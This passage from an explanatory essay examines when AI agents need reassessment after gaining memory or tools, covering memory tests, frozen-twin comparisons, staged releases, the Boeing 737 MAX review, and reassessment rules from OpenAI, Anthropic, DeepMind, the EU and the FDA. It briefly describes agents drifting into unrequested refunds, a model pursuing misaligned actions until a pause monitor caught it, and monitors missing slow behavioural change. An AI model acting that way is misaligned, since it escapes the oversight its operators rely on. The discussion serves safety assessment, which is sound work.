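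To test a new memory this way, testers could give an assistant the same tasks with an empty memory, with accurate notes and with one false note. If they repeat each version often enough to allow for random variation, any remaining difference must come from the notes. Finding no difference is weaker evidence. As Cherep and colleagues point out, failing to detect a capacity does not prove it is absent, and a different false note might have had an effect.

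Other effects of memory take time to develop. In a multi-round sandbox run, an agent works through many sessions in isolation and keeps its memory from one to the next. Testers could use this to check whether a customer-service agent gradually starts giving refunds to people who never asked for them. But the result depends on the customers they invent, and if this behaviour usually begins after 500 sessions, testers are unlikely to see it in a run of 100.

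Richard and colleagues also describe keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the agent as it was at approval. Testers send a sample of real inputs to both versions and compare what they do. This shows how much the working agent's behaviour has changed since approval, but not whether the change is harmful, because an agent that has learned its owner's preferences will also differ from its twin.

### Releasing in stages

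A company can give a new component to a few users first, monitor the results, and then release it to more users or withdraw it. Unlike replaying old conversations, this shows what people ask for once they have the component.

IT Brief New Zealand describes how OpenAI redeployed a model that had misbehaved. OpenAI changed the model's training after finding that it retained instructions less reliably in long runs. It also added a monitor that could pause a session until the user decided whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously pursued misaligned actions, the new controls caught far more of them. This is good evidence that the controls work on failures OpenAI already knew about, but it doesn't show how well they would work on new kinds of failure.

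A small trial is also a poor guide to how agents behave in large groups. If 1,200 agents will eventually share a message board, a 1% trial has 12 of them. Those 12 can form only 66 pairs, less than 0.01% of the 719,400 possible in the full group. A behaviour that depends on many agents communicating might therefore appear only late in the release, when most users already have the component.

Some monitors continually update their baseline for normal behaviour, so they can miss a slow change. Richard and colleagues recommend also comparing the agent with a fixed reference.

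Removing a component does not undo what the agent has already done. A company can switch off a memory in minutes, but it can't recall the emails that the agent sent because of a false note in that memory. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast for a large organisation, but it is longer than the thirteen seconds that the four failures at Three Mile Island took.

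### The Boeing 737 MAX

Changes can have unexpected effects even in aircraft, which have fixed parts and strict regulators. For the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design, Boeing fitted larger engines further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with a control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The first version activated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings activated it repeatedly on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

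The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that included experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined how the US Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft. In October 2019 the panel reported that Boeing's certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as one complete function. Information about MCAS was scattered across many documents and went to separate groups of officials, which made its effect on the aircraft hard to recognise.

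The rule for changed aircraft contributed to the problem by focusing attention on the changed parts and the areas they affected. The panel found that this focus did not adequately address cumulative effects, the integration of systems, or how people would respond. It recommended evaluating every change from the top down across the whole aircraft system, including the flight and maintenance crews, which it counted as part of that system. The equivalent for an AI assistant would be to test a new memory together with the browser, the payment tool and the person who approves purchases, because that person might check less carefully once the assistant seems to know what they like.

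The 737 MAX supports the case for whole-system testing more than the claim that complex systems are unpredictable, because anyone who examined the design of MCAS as a whole could have seen that it depended on one sensor. Boeing later made it compare two sensors and limited how often it could act, and regulators cleared the aircraft to fly again. Their assessment remains useful because the aircraft does not rewrite its control functions between flights, whereas an agent with a memory may behave differently after every session.

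### When the rules require a new assessment

Testing a whole system is expensive, so companies and regulators need rules for which changes require it. OpenAI's November statement describes reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release to customers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out when the company will revise its risk report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act. The table compares these rules with some from the EU and the US. The last column covers the case where the company adds a tool or memory without any new training.

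| Rule | What prompts a new assessment | Would a new tool or memory? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stage reviews | A model moves to the next stage | Apparently not, if customers already have the model |
| OpenAI's risk reports | A material change in capabilities, or in risk from how the model is used or integrated | Only if OpenAI judges the change material |
| EU rules on high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | Possibly |
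| EU guidelines on modified models | Retraining with more than a third of the original computing power | No |
| US rules on medical devices | A change outside the approved plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Probably |

OpenAI recognises in its framework that tools can make a model more dangerous. Its top tier for biological risk includes a model that, when connected to the right equipment, could make a biological threat without human help. New equipment could therefore move a model into that tier without further training. OpenAI also treats a single round of capability tests as a lower limit on what a model may be able to do in use. But it will revise a risk report only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. It also considers every six months whether to revise the reports on its most capable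 models. It sees no need to do so if their capabilities haven't materially changed or if a more capable model is due within a month.

The EU's code of practice for the most capable models, which this framework is meant to satisfy, lists access to additional tools as an example of a change that can require an update. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also covers significant new features that make an earlier report no longer applicable. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions published findings for Operator and deep research, two products that let a model use the web. But those products also involved new training, so they don't show what OpenAI would do if it added only a tool. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The following month, OpenAI's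 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A new tool would not trigger that requirement, because it applies only to training.

Other laboratories have used computing power or elapsed time to decide when to test again. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and in ways of drawing out a model's abilities. In its first framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A new tool would not have triggered either rule by itself. In 2026 Anthropic adopted risk reports every three to six months.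 These could cover a new tool, but perhaps only months after customers had started using it.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its purpose. Giving the program a memory might qualify if earlier applicants could then influence the scores of later ones, but not if the company had planned for the memory in the first assessment. An assistant that books flights is probably not high-risk, so this rule would not apply to it.

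Under the compute test, which the European Commission set out in guidelines in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties if its retraining uses more than a third of the original training compute. The test doesn't cover adding a tool, which requires no retraining. It also wouldn't cover fine-tuning on a small dataset such as the insecure code, which takes very little computing power.

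In the US, the maker of an AI medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve future changes together with the device. The maker describes each planned change, the tests it must pass and its likely effects, including how the changes might affect one another. It can then make those changes without a new application. Mirto and colleagues note that the agency's guidance on such plans is final, while its guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life is still a draft. The approach suits familiar changes, such as retraining on more X-rays, better than new kinds of component, because a maker can plan only for components it has thought of.

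Most of the rules that could cover a new tool require a judgment about its effects before anyone has tested it. OpenAI needs grounds to believe that the tool has increased the risk, and a device maker has to decide whether it could affect safety. The compute test is easier to apply but ignores tools. A better rule might depend on what the component lets the assistant do. For example, a company could commit to retesting the whole assistant whenever a component lets it read text from strangers, take a new kind of action, keep information between sessions or exchange messages with other agents. Richard and colleagues describe a similar rule that would reopen the assessment of a team of agents whenever its members or structure change.

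Such a rule would be easiest to apply where one organisation controls every agent, unlike on the shared platforms that Reid and colleagues describe. Even then, somebody has to notice the connection. OpenAI's package registry would have prompted a new test under this rule only if the people applying it had realised that agents could use the registry to send messages.
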